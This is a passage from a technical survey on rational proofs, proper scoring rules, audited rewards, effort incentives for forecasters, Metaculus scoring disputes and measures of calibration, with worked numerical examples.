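Azar and Micali prove that when the prover does know the answers, a single message from it is enough for every problem in the class #P, which includes very hard problems. Solving a #P problem means counting the candidates that pass some fast test, such as the ways to color a map with three colors so that no neighbors match. Each problem can be translated into a formula with the same count, and the checker's work grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

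A truthful count also gives the answer to a yes-or-no question: whether at least half of all settings are solutions. Under widely believed assumptions, not every question of this type can be settled by a classical proof with a single message from the prover.

With more rounds, the test can itself contain a counting question. Suppose a formula has two groups of variables, and the checker wants to know how many settings of the first group make the formula true for most settings of the second. The checker draws a setting of the first group at random. It cannot tell whether that setting qualifies, so it asks the prover and pays for the answer by the same rule. It then uses that answer to score the prover's count of first-group settings.

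Now the prover might lie about the inner question if the lie raises a later payment. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments so that a prover who lies always loses more on the current payment than it could gain on all the later ones. If a lie can lose the prover as little as a trillionth of the first payment, the second payment can be only about a trillionth of the first. The incentives remain correct, but the later ones become even harder to notice.

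With a fixed number of rounds, the protocols cover exactly the counting hierarchy, the class of problems that can be written as counting questions nested to a fixed depth. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, they cover every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Classical interactive proofs cover the same problems, so payments no longer extend what a checker can learn when the number of rounds can grow.

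### Why the draw must be unpredictable

If the checker always tested the same setting, the prover could test it too. The prover would then report that all settings are solutions or that none are, depending on the result, and collect the full payment of 2. More generally, anyone can evaluate a payment rule without randomness for any proposed answer, so the prover looks for the answer with the highest payment. Azar and Micali show that such rules work only for optimization problems with an easily computed score, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and complexity theorists believe that counting is harder than these problems.

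The prover must also commit to its answer before it can predict the draw. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta studied what happens if the prover can predict the draw before committing. They did so because rational proofs would suit smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release money automatically. A smart contract would also stop a dishonest checker from rigging the draw or leaving without paying. But exchanging several rounds of messages with a blockchain is slow. Cryptographers often shorten classical proofs by replacing the checker's random choices with the output of a public hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but seemingly random way.

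Campanelli and Datta tried this on two established rational protocols, and both lost their guarantees. In the simplest attack, the prover uses the hash function to work out which parts of the input the checker will look at. If two inputs differ only in a part the checker will skip but have different correct answers, the prover can give one input's answer for the other and still collect the reward for an honest answer. Including a summary of the whole input in the hash stops this attack, but Campanelli and Datta found others that still work.

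### Protocols with a larger reward gap

The reward gap in #SAT is tiny because an error of one in the count changes the share of satisfying assignments by only 1/2^n. Other protocols get a larger gap by checking the steps of a computation. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, describe one for circuits, which compute an answer by combining values two at a time in layers. The prover states the final output and the two values that went into the last step. The checker confirms that these two values produce the stated output, picks one of them at random, and asks for the two values that produced it. They repeat this until they reach the original input, which the checker can read.

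If the final output is wrong but every step looks consistent, at least one of the two values behind each wrong value must also be wrong. The checker follows a wrong value with probability at least 1/2 at each layer. With ten layers, it therefore finds a contradiction with probability at least 1/1,024. If it pays nothing when it finds one, a false answer costs about a tenth of a percent of the fee. That is still small, but it is roughly a billion times the reward gap in the 20-variable example. (A debate in which the parties put probabilities on subclaims can follow a single chain of claims in much the same way.)

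A larger gap usually involves a trade-off. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, study one-round protocols whose checker has very little memory and randomness, and find that a larger gap narrows the class of questions these protocols can handle. They also show that if the expected payments for true and false statements are far enough apart, the checker can drop the payments and use the protocol as a classical proof. In the earlier paper, Chen and colleagues let the checker compare the answers of two provers that cannot talk to each other. A wrong answer can then cost a constant fraction of the payment, even on problems that a single prover is believed unable to handle.

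Campanelli and colleagues prove that short rational proofs with a noticeable gap are impossible for NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short witnesses. They avoid this result by assuming that the prover also has limited computing power, so that cryptography can constrain it. For ordinary polynomial-time computations, they build a protocol they consider practical on common hardware.

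### Settling a random sample of questions

Sometimes a payer can afford to compute any one answer but not all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and settling each one costs $100. The payer can collect all the reports and then audit each question with probability a = 0.02. For each audited question, the payer computes the answer and pays the score divided by a. It pays nothing for the others. If S is the expected score for a report, the forecaster expects a × S/a = S, the same as if the payer had settled every question. The best report is still the forecaster's own probability, and the average cost of settling falls from $100,000 to $2,000.

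The forecaster bears more risk, because a Brier reward between 0 and 1 becomes a 2% chance of receiving up to 50. Someone who scores 0.85 on each of 1,000 questions expects a total of 850, with a standard deviation of about 190. A forecaster who dislikes risk might distort the reports to reduce this variation. Strict propriety guarantees that honest reporting is best only if the forecaster cares just about the average reward.

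If the payer only wants honest reports, it need not divide by a as long as every report has the same chance of an audit, because multiplying all expected scores by the same number does not change which report is best. The payer must divide by a when the chance depends on the report. A payer may well want to audit confident reports more often, since errors in them can do the most damage.

Suppose the payer audits half of the reports that are at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, audits a tenth of the rest, and pays the plain Brier reward for each audited question. A forecaster who believes 0.8 expects 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.084 from reporting 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.415, almost five times as much, from exaggerating to 0.9. If the payer divides each reward by the audit rate for that report, the expected payments return to 0.84 and 0.83, and the forecaster again does best by reporting 0.8.

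This repair requires every report to have some chance of being audited. If the payer audits only confident reports, forecasters have an incentive to overstate their confidence to earn a reward, or understate it to avoid a fine. With the Brier reward, a forecaster who believes 0.6 earns nothing by reporting 0.6 but expects to earn 0.67 by reporting 0.9. With a fine equal to the Brier loss, a forecaster who believes 0.95 can avoid an expected fine of 0.0475 by reporting 0.89.

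The audit must also not favor one answer. This is a real risk when only one answer has a short witness. If the payer settles whether a formula has a solution only when somebody produces one, every settled question has the answer "yes", and the best report is always 1. In a milder case, the payer settles every true statement but only half of the false ones. A forecaster who gives a statement probability 0.5 then does best by reporting 2/3, the share of true statements among those settled.

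Audits can also test whether somebody did the work at all. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) considers a worker who is paid a fee R to train a machine-learning model but may skip some of the training. Full training costs M, and a worker caught cheating pays a fine of γ times the fee. If a check has probability d of catching a worker who skips all the training, skipping earns (1 − d)R − dγR on average, while honest training earns R − M. Honest training earns more when d exceeds M/((1 + γ)R). With a fee of $1,000 and a cost of $600, the check must catch more than 60% of such workers if there is no fine, but only more than 30% if the fine equals the fee.

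Fines work only if the payer can collect them, which may require a deposit. Rational proofs need no deposit, as Campanelli and Datta point out, and neither do audited Brier rewards, because the payments never fall below zero. But an audited score rewards only accuracy, so a forecaster with many questions and limited computing time may earn more from many quick guesses than from a few careful answers.

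### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that the payer ends up with the right answer. Suppose instead that the payer's answer key has 5% of its answers flipped at random. A statement that the forecaster believes with probability p will be marked true with probability

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

A strictly proper rule rewards the forecaster for predicting the key. If the key is wrong 5% of the time, a forecaster whose belief is 0.99 does best to report 0.941, and one who is certain does best to report 0.95. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.941 raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.0024 but lowers the expected logarithmic score by 0.057.

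A payer who knows the error rate can undo the distortion by subtracting 0.05 from the report and dividing by 0.9, which turns 0.941 back into 0.99. But beliefs of 0.99 and 0.9999 now lead to best reports of 0.941 and 0.950, so the forecaster has much less reason to work out which belief is right. An imperfect key therefore weakens the case for using the logarithmic score on mathematical claims.

Answer keys are wrong often enough to matter. FrontierMath, maintained by the research organization Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*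 (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

These figures don't give the rate of wrong answer keys, because they also count other errors, such as faulty problem statements. If a quarter of the 147 affected problems had wrong keys, that would be about 10% of the original set. These errors would also differ from random flips of the grade. FrontierMath answers are often whole numbers or formulas, so a wrong key marks a correct answer as wrong but almost never marks a wrong answer as correct. With 10% wrong keys, a solver who is certain of an answer should report a 0.9 chance of being marked correct, while one who is certain of being wrong should still report 0.

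Errors in the answer key are probably not spread evenly across problems. If the key is wrong most often on the hardest problems, no single correction fits every report. A forecaster who can guess where the key is wrong also has a reason to match its errors.

### Questions that no payment rule can settle

The payer may never learn the answers to some questions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, sort statements by what would settle a bet on them. The statement "the 10^100th digit of pi is 7" is decidable in principle, because a known computation would eventually give the answer. The statement "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is verifiable, because one example would prove it true. Its negation, Goldbach's conjecture, is falsifiable. A payer can still write a contract on a falsifiable statement by paying $1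 now and requiring the holder to return the dollar if a counterexample is found.

A contract on the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 is harder to write. The payer cannot settle the claim by searching, because any list of pairs is finite and a larger pair may exist beyond where the search stopped. The payer could agree to pay if a mathematician proves the claim, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that people would then be betting on whether someone will prove it, not on whether it is true. If the payer counts a statement as false when nobody has proved it by the deadline, a forecaster who is 99% sure that it is true but sees only a 20% chance of a proof by then should report 20%.

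The payer could instead make provisional payments and revise them every day, as long as they eventually approach the right amount. Checking the statement each day for numbers up to some limit, and raising the limit daily, does not always achieve this. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the counterexample "some number is at least as large as every number." This statement is false, but it is true among the numbers up to 100, because 100 is such a number. The same holds for any other limit, so the payer would always pay as if the statement were true.

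Provably, no cleverer method works for all statements of arithmetic. Statements can be ranked by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" phrases they use. Suppose a program computed, for each statement and each day, a provisional score that approached the logarithmic score for the correct answer. Saying that the scores approach a given value takes three alternating phrases: for every margin of error, there is a day such that on every later day the score is within that margin. Every statement with four alternating phrases would then be equivalent to one with three, which theorems going back to Alfred Tarski rule out. So no such program can handle all statements with four alternating phrases. The limit lemma, a standard result of computability theory, lowers the number to two, and the claim about pairs of primes has two.

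As with averaging, the result applies only to classes of statements, since one of two constant payment rules is correct for any single statement.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting people trade the right to play a game. One player defends the statement and the other attacks it. At each "there is" the defender names a finite set of candidates, and at each "for every" the attacker names a finite set of challenges, until a computation can settle the remaining claim. The defender wins $1 if that claim is true. The price of the defender's position need not equal anyone's probability that the statement is true, because someone who is sure that a suitable number exists but has no idea how to find it would pay little for that position.

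## When the reward pays for computing and when it pays for guessing

A payer may use a scoring rule to learn the probability a forecaster already has, or to pay the forecaster to compute more. A rule can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a forecaster who has done no computing and reports a 10% chance that a distant digit of pi is 7 is reporting honestly. If the digits are as evenly spread as they seem, such reports will also be calibrated, but the payer could have arrived at 10% without the forecaster.

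### How long a forecaster keeps computing

Suppose the payer offers K dollars times the Brier reward. A forecaster who gives the fact probability p expects K(1 − p(1 − p)) from reporting now, and K from computing the answer first. Computing is therefore worth K × p(1 − p) to the forecaster, who will compute only if the cost is less than that amount.

For the digit of pi, p = 0.1 and computing is worth 0.09K. If the computation costs $5, K has to be above $55.56. At that K, the forecaster could collect about $50.56 on average without computing anything, so most of the payment is for guessing. A forecaster who is already 99% sure of an answer has even less reason to check it, and K would have to be above about $505 to justify a $5 check.

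Many computations can stop partway. Take the random odd number near one million from the earlier example, and let q be the probability of "prime" after some trial divisions. The next prime to try, r, divides about 1/r of the numbers still in play. The report for those falls to 0, and the report for the others rises to qr/(r − 1). The expected Brier loss falls by q²/(r − 1). With K = $100, the gains are these:

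| Next prime to try | Report so far | Expected gain from trying it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.145 | $1.05 |
| 7 | 0.271 | $1.23 |
| 37 | 0.474 | $0.62 |
| 59 | 0.532 | $0.49 |
| 101 | 0.602 | $0.36 |

A forecaster who pays 50 cents per division stops after 53 divisions, with about 27% of the odd numbers still unsettled. The forecaster honestly reports a probability of 0.532 that each of these is prime, which is little better than a coin toss. The forecaster doesn't continue because settling a number could remove an expected loss of $24.90, but if the number is prime, it takes 152 more divisions, which cost $76.

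The gain doesn't fall at every step, so looking only one division ahead can be a mistake. At $1.10 per division, trying 3 alone isn't worth it, but trying 3 and then continuing to 5 and 7 until a divisor turns up makes about 7 cents on average.

### Which rule buys the most precision?

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) compares proper rules by how much evidence they induce a forecaster to buy. In its model, a coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, and before any flips every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The forecaster can flip the coin any number of times, at a cost of c per flip, before reporting a probability of heads. After k heads in n flips, the forecaster's probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Someone then flips the coin once more and scores the report against the result.

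Their motivating example is a forecast of which of two advertisements a user will click, where the forecaster can pay other people to choose between the two. The model also fits a forecaster in the #SAT protocol who tests random settings instead of counting the solutions. In that case, the checker's draw corresponds to tomorrow's flip.

Under any strictly proper rule, another flip raises the expected reward, though perhaps by less than c. The gain depends on the curve R in Savage's construction, where R(q) is the payment that an honest forecaster with belief q expects. Neyman and colleagues show that after n flips, one more raises the expected reward by about q(1 − q)R″(q)/(2n²), where R″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The forecaster stops when this gain falls to c, after about √(p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2c)) flips.

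Any rule buys more flips if the payer doubles all the payments, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues set it so that a report of 1/2 with no flips earns 0 on average, and a forecaster who knew p exactly would earn 1 on average over all coins. If a flip costs 1/100,000 on this scale, the formula gives roughly these numbers of flips:

| Coin's chance of heads | Brier reward | Logarithmic score |
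|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 548 | 509 |
| 0.1 | 329 | 509 |
| 0.01 | 109 | 509 |

The Brier reward buys slightly more work on fair coins and much less on coins that nearly always land the same way. To sum this up in one number, Neyman and colleagues define the incentivization index

Ind = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/R″(x))^(1/4) dx,

and lower is better. They prove that as c shrinks, the average distance between the report and p approaches 0.95 × Ind × c^(1/4). They also find the only rule with the lowest possible index, 0.253. The logarithmic score has 0.260, the Brier reward 0.279, and the spherical score, another well-known proper rule, 0.296. At the cost used in the table, the average errors are about 1.35 percentage points for the best rule, 1.39 for the logarithmic score, 1.49 for the Brier reward and 1.58 for the spherical score.

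These differences are rather small, and the ranking changes if the payer mostly wants to avoid large errors. When the payer judges the forecaster by the 16th power of the error, the Brier reward is almost optimal and beats the logarithmic score. Larger payments also reduce the error, but the payer has to pay 16 times as much to halve it. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips, and the number of flips grows with the square root of the payment.

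The theorem covers only small costs, although simulations by Neyman and colleagues gave similar results for larger ones. A more serious limit for mathematical questions is that every flip in the model gives the forecaster some information, while computing a digit of pi may reveal nothing about it until the computation finishes. If so, the forecaster faces the all-or-nothing choice from the start of this section.

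### A fixed budget and many questions

So far the forecaster has had one question and could do as much computing as was worthwhile. Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, considered a prover with many tasks to choose from and limited time. They showed that fast, wrong answers can then earn more in total than slow, correct ones, because the prover can give more of them in the time available.

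Under the Brier reward, a forecaster can earn more by guessing than by computing, even if every report is honest. Suppose a forecaster has 100 units of computing. Working out one answer takes all 100 units and earns 1. Reporting 0.5 takes one unit, mostly for reading the question, and earns 0.75 whatever the answer is, so 100 such reports earn 75.

With a fixed budget, higher stakes don't help. Ten times the pay makes a full answer worth 10, but it also makes the hundred guesses the forecaster gives up for it worth 750. For a single task, Campanelli and Gennaro (2017) explain in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* that a payer can always make the work worthwhile by multiplying the reward by C/Δ, where C is the cost of the work and Δ is the reward gap. (The $55.56 for the digit of pi is $5/0.09.) Campanelli and Gennaro trace the fixed-budget problem to the shape of scoring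 rules, which reduce the reward only slowly as a report moves away from the truth.

An obvious fix is to use the reward 1 − 4(q − y)², which gives 0 for a report of 0.5 and 1 for a certain, correct report. It equals four times the Brier reward, minus 3, so it is still strictly proper. An honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn (2p − 1)².

The forecaster could instead use a shortcut that takes one unit and picks the right answer 70% of the time. Putting 0.7 on the answer it picks scores 0.64 when that answer is right and −0.96 when it is wrong. The average is 0.16 a question, or 16 for the whole budget, compared with 1 for the full computation. Any one-unit shortcut that is right more than 55% of the time beats the full computation. If the full computation took 10,000 units, that threshold would fall to 50.5%.

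The payer must also be able to collect the forecaster's losses. If it pays zero whenever the formula gives a negative number, a forecaster with a belief of 0.5 does best to claim certainty, for a 50% chance of receiving 1.

Whether the 16 against 1 is a fault depends on what the payer wants. A report of 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25. The shortcut reduces this to 0.21 on each of a hundred questions, a total improvement of 4, while the full computation improves one question by 0.25. The ratio is again 16 to 1, so the reward suits a payer who cares about total accuracy over all the questions, but not one who needs a particular answer to be right.

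Fixing the list of questions in advance has much the same effect as the repair. Suppose the payer scores all 100 questions on a list with the plain Brier reward and counts a missing report as 0.5. Guessing every question earns 75, solving one and guessing the rest earns 75.25, and using the shortcut on every question earns 79. The forecaster no longer gains by taking on more questions, and payments never go negative, but the shortcut still earns the most on a list this long. On lists of up to six questions, solving one and guessing the rest earns more than the shortcut (4.75 against 4.74 for six). With a single question, the full computation earns 1, the shortcut 0.79 and the guess 0.75, and the forecaster has nothing else to use the budget on.

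A payer who wants full computations from a long list could widen the reward gap by making partial knowledge nearly worthless. In Savage's construction, the payer would replace the curve (2p − 1)² with one that is flatter in the middle, such as (2p − 1)⁶. The 70% shortcut then earns about 0.004 a question, or 0.41 for the whole budget, so the full computation earns more. But a shortcut that is right 80% of the time would still earn 4.7 over the same budget, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong now owes 11. Because the curve is so flat in the middle, a forecaster who believes 0.6 also loses less than 0.0001 by reporting 0.5, which leaves almost no incentive to report moderate probabilities honestly.

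### Paying in proportion to the work

Campanelli and Gennaro ask for a stronger guarantee and call a rational proof that meets it sequentially composable. If any set of low-effort runs together takes no more computation than one honest run, their total expected reward must not exceed the honest run's reward by more than a small allowance. When the prover gets either a fixed fee or nothing, it is enough that a prover who does some fraction of the honest work is paid with probability at most about that fraction.

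In 2015 they achieved this for some circuits with a layer-by-layer check like the one described earlier. The 2017 protocol works for a broader class of computations and is most efficient for those that need little memory. In the version that uses cryptography, it runs as follows:

1. The prover runs the program and records a snapshot of the machine after every step. Before any questions, it commits to the whole list by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint, which would expose any later change.
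2. The prover reveals the final snapshot, which contains the answer, and the one halfway through.
3. The checker picks one half of the run at random and asks for the snapshot in the middle of that half. They repeat this until two neighbouring snapshots remain.
4. The checker carries out that single step. If it leads from one snapshot to the next, the prover gets the full fee, and otherwise nothing.

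A program of about a million steps takes 20 halvings. A prover who has computed 1% of the steps correctly is paid about 1% of the time. A hundred such runs cost as much as one full run and earn one fee on average, so the prover gains nothing by doing part of many computations instead of all of one. The fee only has to exceed the cost of the full computation, since each extra step then adds more to the expected fee than it costs.

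Without the commitment, the prover could cheat with almost no computing by inventing snapshots until the last round and then computing one valid step for the checker to test. This cheat fails only if the random choices lead back to the starting snapshot, which the checker knows, and that happens about once in a million runs. Campanelli and Gennaro also consider demanding instant replies, so that the prover has no time to compute during the questions. But a network delay usually lasts much longer than one step of a program.

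The guarantee also depends on the assumption that nobody can produce valid steps with less computation than running the program takes. This assumption fails if a prover has stored the answer to a question or can reuse work from a similar one, so Campanelli and Gennaro state the guarantee for questions drawn from a given distribution.

This protocol pays for definite answers and does not use probability reports such as 70%. It also pays for running one particular program, even if a quicker method would give the same answer. All the sequentially composable proofs that Campanelli and Gennaro knew of in 2017 relied on spot checks, and none used a scoring rule. They left open whether a sequentially composable proof could be built on a scoring rule instead.

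### Lying early to earn more later

Repeated scoring can also reward lying. Suppose a payer has 100 statements and wants to pay only for improvements on a baseline. It first asks the forecaster what share of the statements are true, and scores this report b with the Brier reward on a randomly chosen statement. It then asks for a probability q for each statement in turn and pays (b − y)² − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so that repeating the baseline earns nothing.

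If half the statements are true and the forecaster can work out every one, an honest baseline of 0.5 earns 0.75 at first and then 0.25 per statement. A baseline of 0 earns only 0.5 at first, but then an average of 0.5 per statement. Over 100 statements, a forecaster who reports 0 instead of 0.5 therefore loses 0.25 at first and gains an average of 25 afterwards.

For their protocols with several rounds, Azar and Micali first assume that the checker asks a different prover in each round, so no prover can profit later from their own lie. With a single prover, they use the shrinking payments described earlier, and the smallest expected loss from a lie determines how fast the payments must shrink. Suppose every payment is between 0 and 1, and let Δ be the smallest expected loss from a lie in the round where the prover tells it. Azar and Micali multiply the i-th payment by γ^(i−1), where γ = Δ/(1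 + Δ). All the payments after the first then add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) = Δ, so a prover who lies in the first round expects to lose more than they could gain later. The same argument applies in every later round.

For the 100 statements, this keeps the forecaster honest about the baseline but leaves almost no reason to compute. If the forecaster reports the baseline in whole percentage points, the smallest lie lowers the expected score by 0.01² = 0.0001, and γ is about 1/10,000. Even if the first payment can reach $1,000, working out the first statement earns about 2.5 cents, and working out the second earns a ten-thousandth of that. The payer would do better to get the baseline from another source.

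### The dispute over points on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events for points. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a 2021 dispute among several bloggers about whether those points rewarded the right behaviour. Everyone agreed that the scoring rule was proper, but Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that it gave people poor incentives when deciding whether to forecast and how much effort to make. On many questions, even the worst possible forecast earned points, so someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would finish ahead of someone who spent an hour researching one.

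Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, and that a small average gain encourages them to take part. A good forecast still earned many more points than a bad one. People who only wanted easy points would do best by copying the community's current forecast, say 35.8%, which leaves it unchanged. Copying does make the forecast look better supported than it is, since a thousand people seem to have arrived at the same number. Astral Codex Ten described this reply as partly reassuring, but said that taking part was still less appealing when careful forecasts earned fewer points than spamming.

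Aguirre's defence is reasonable for a site meant mainly to produce a good community forecast. It is weaker for a payer who wants people to do hard computations, because copying the community forecast adds nothing and still earns points. Astral Codex Ten contrasts Metaculus with PredictIt, a market where people bet real money and profit only by beating the other bettors. The crowd's forecast is in effect the baseline there, so copying it earns nothing.

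Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that Metaculus tournaments, which paid prizes only to the top few, discouraged forecasters from sharing information and gave them a reason to distort their probabilities. For example, ten forecasters might all believe a statement has probability 0.7 and compete for one prize, awarded for the best score on that statement alone. If the other nine report 0.7, the tenth can report 0.8 and win whenever the statement is true, which is 70% of the time. An honest report would put the tenth in a ten-way tie, with a one-in-ten share of the prize.

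According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all of the site's scores are based on the logarithmic score, which is proper. But using a proper rule on each question doesn't determine which questions people answer, and the way a site combines the scores can matter more. Totals favour people who answer everything, while averages favour people who avoid hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier loss of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question on which their honest probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, and these are the questions on which the payer has the most to learn.

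## What many scored answers show about calibration

An average score combines calibration and resolution in one number. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates them for the Brier loss.

### Splitting the Brier loss

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to 500 arithmetic statements, of which 350 are true, and 0.3 to another 500, of which 150 are true.

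Take all the statements that received the same report r, and let o be the share of them that are true. Their average loss is

o(1 − r)² + (1 − o)r² = (r − o)² + o(1 − o).

This is the earlier formula for the expected loss, with the observed share o in place of the belief p. Now let ō be the share of true statements in the whole set. Averaged over the groups, o(1 − o) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o − ō)², so

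mean Brier loss = average of (r − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

where each group counts in proportion to its size. The average of (r − o)² measures miscalibration, and the average of (o − ō)² measures resolution. The base uncertainty, ō(1 − ō), is the loss of someone who knows only the overall share and reports it every time. In the example, ō is 0.5:

| Report r | Share true o | (r − o)² | (o − ō)² |
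|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.040 |

The mean loss is therefore 0.005 − 0.040 + 0.250 = 0.215.

Changing every 0.8 to 0.7 would remove the 0.005 and leave 0.210, the refinement loss in Foster and Hart's terms. Reporting 0.5 every time would also remove the 0.005, but the loss would rise to 0.250.

The split is informative only if many statements share each report. If all 1,000 reports differ slightly, every group contains one statement, o is always 0 or 1, and the formula counts the entire loss as miscalibration. Analysts therefore usually pool nearby reports into bins, such as all reports from 0.75 to 0.85.

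### How many questions it takes

A payer needs many scored answers to tell whether the reports of 0.8 were too high or the forecaster was just unlucky. Suppose the right report is 0.7, and compare the forecaster with a rival who gives it. The rival's Brier loss is lower by 0.15 on each false statement and higher by 0.05 on each true one. On average the rival gains 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01 per question, but the gain has a standard deviation of about 0.092, so its average over n questions has a standard error of 0.092/√n. The expected gain reaches two standard errors at n = 336. With only 84 questions, the forecaster who reports 0.8 would still finish ahead about one time in six.

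Comparing the observed share directly with 0.8 takes about 84 questions to reach two standard errors. Comparing scores takes four times as many, because the rival scores better whenever the observed share is below 0.75, which is only half as far from 0.7 as 0.8 is.

If the right report is p and a forecaster is off by δ, it takes 16p(1 − p)/δ² questions to separate the Brier losses of the two reports by two standard errors. When p is 0.7, that is 336 questions for an error of 0.1 and 1,344 for an error of 0.05. Near certainty, the choice of scoring rule matters too. If a forecaster reports 0.999 when 0.99 is right, detecting the error takes about 1,960 questions with the Brier loss and about 1,070 with the logarithmic score.

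These figures assume independent questions, which the payer can get by drawing each one separately at random from a large class. The questions are no longer independent if the payer picks a conjecture and asks about ten of its consequences. If questions come in groups of ten that always share the same answer, the payer needs 3,360 questions instead of 336. If the correlation within each group is only 0.2, the payer needs 336 × (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 941.

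### When a low score implies calibration

A forecaster can look for miscalibration by checking whether an adjustment that depends only on the reported probability, such as changing every 0.8 to 0.7, would lower the loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strictly proper rule, reports are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers the expected loss. If 70% of the statements given 0.8 are true, changing those reports to 0.7 lowers the expected loss, but if 80% are true, no change does.

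Getting the lowest loss that a method allows does not guarantee calibration, because the method may be unable to make the necessary adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn a measurement x into a probability that y = 1. Half the cases have y = 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have y = 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The correct probability that y = 1 is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. The S-curve with the lowest logarithmic loss gives about 0.76 at x = 0.8, where y is 1 only half the time, and about 0.86 at x = 1.25, where y is always 1. Reporting 0.5 for every case would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

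Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only smooth adjustments, in which the change made to two reports differs by no more than the reports themselves do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in Brier loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, the largest average of (y − r) × w(r) over all weightings w that stay between −1 and 1 and vary just as gently. Their theorem is

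(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

For the 1,000 statements, the gap is 0.005 and the smooth calibration error is 0.05, so the theorem's inequality becomes 0.0025 ≤ 0.005 ≤ 0.1. A forecaster who could gain no more than 0.0001 from any smooth adjustment has a smooth calibration error of at most 0.01.

This suggests why training on a proper loss often produces calibrated models. A neural network with an extra layer can compute a smooth adjustment of its own output, so further training should make any such adjustment that would greatly lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove this in some settings and offer it as a heuristic elsewhere. Calibration on new questions also requires that no such adjustment would lower the loss on those questions. A model that has memorized a small training set can have a very low loss there and still be miscalibrated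 elsewhere.

### Why calibration makes a poor reward

A payer who wants calibrated reports might try to reward low calibration error directly. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between each report and the share of statements given that report that are true. For the 1,000 statements, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A forecaster can reduce this error by discarding information. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the statements all have different probabilities, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster gives each statement a different report, so each "share" is 0 or 1, and the expected calibration error is about 0.48. With 1,000 statements, a forecaster who always reports 0.5 can expect an error of about 0.013. The paper also proves that under all previously known calibration measures,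 replacing every report with the average report never increases the error, whatever the answers are.

If the payer reveals each answer before asking the next question, a forecaster can also cover up bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster who judges statements in groups of three. The first is as unpredictable as a coin toss, such as the claim that a far digit of pi is even. The forecaster knows that the second is false and the third is true, so the honest reports are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 300 such groups, the number of true first statements will typically differ from 150 by about 7, which gives the honest forecaster a calibration error of about 0.008.

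A dishonest forecaster can reduce this to exactly zero. Whenever the coin-toss statement turns out true, they also report 0.5 for the next statement, which they know is false, and whenever it turns out false, they do so for the statement they know is true. Exactly half of the statements given 0.5 are then true, but the average Brier loss doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

The problem also arises outside contrived sequences. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like the square root of the number of questions, while some dishonest strategy keeps it far lower. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes the same incentive to offset past errors under measures based on how useful forecasts are for decisions.

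Proper scoring rules avoid these problems, but they don't measure calibration alone. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 50% for every fair coin toss has a Brier loss of 0.25, because of the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition.

### Calibration measures that favour honesty

When the forecaster submits all the reports before seeing any answers, a small change to the usual measure removes the incentive to lie. Hartline and colleagues sort the reports into bins, add up the errors r − y in each bin, square each total, add the squares, and divide by the square of the number of questions. One part of the expected result is zero for honest reports. The other part comes from the randomness of the answers, and the reports can't change it. The standard squared version also divides each bin's total by the number of reports in the bin. Each extra bin then adds noise, so forecasters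 gain by using fewer distinct reports. Hartline and colleagues recommend a measure with just two bins, averaged over every possible boundary between them.

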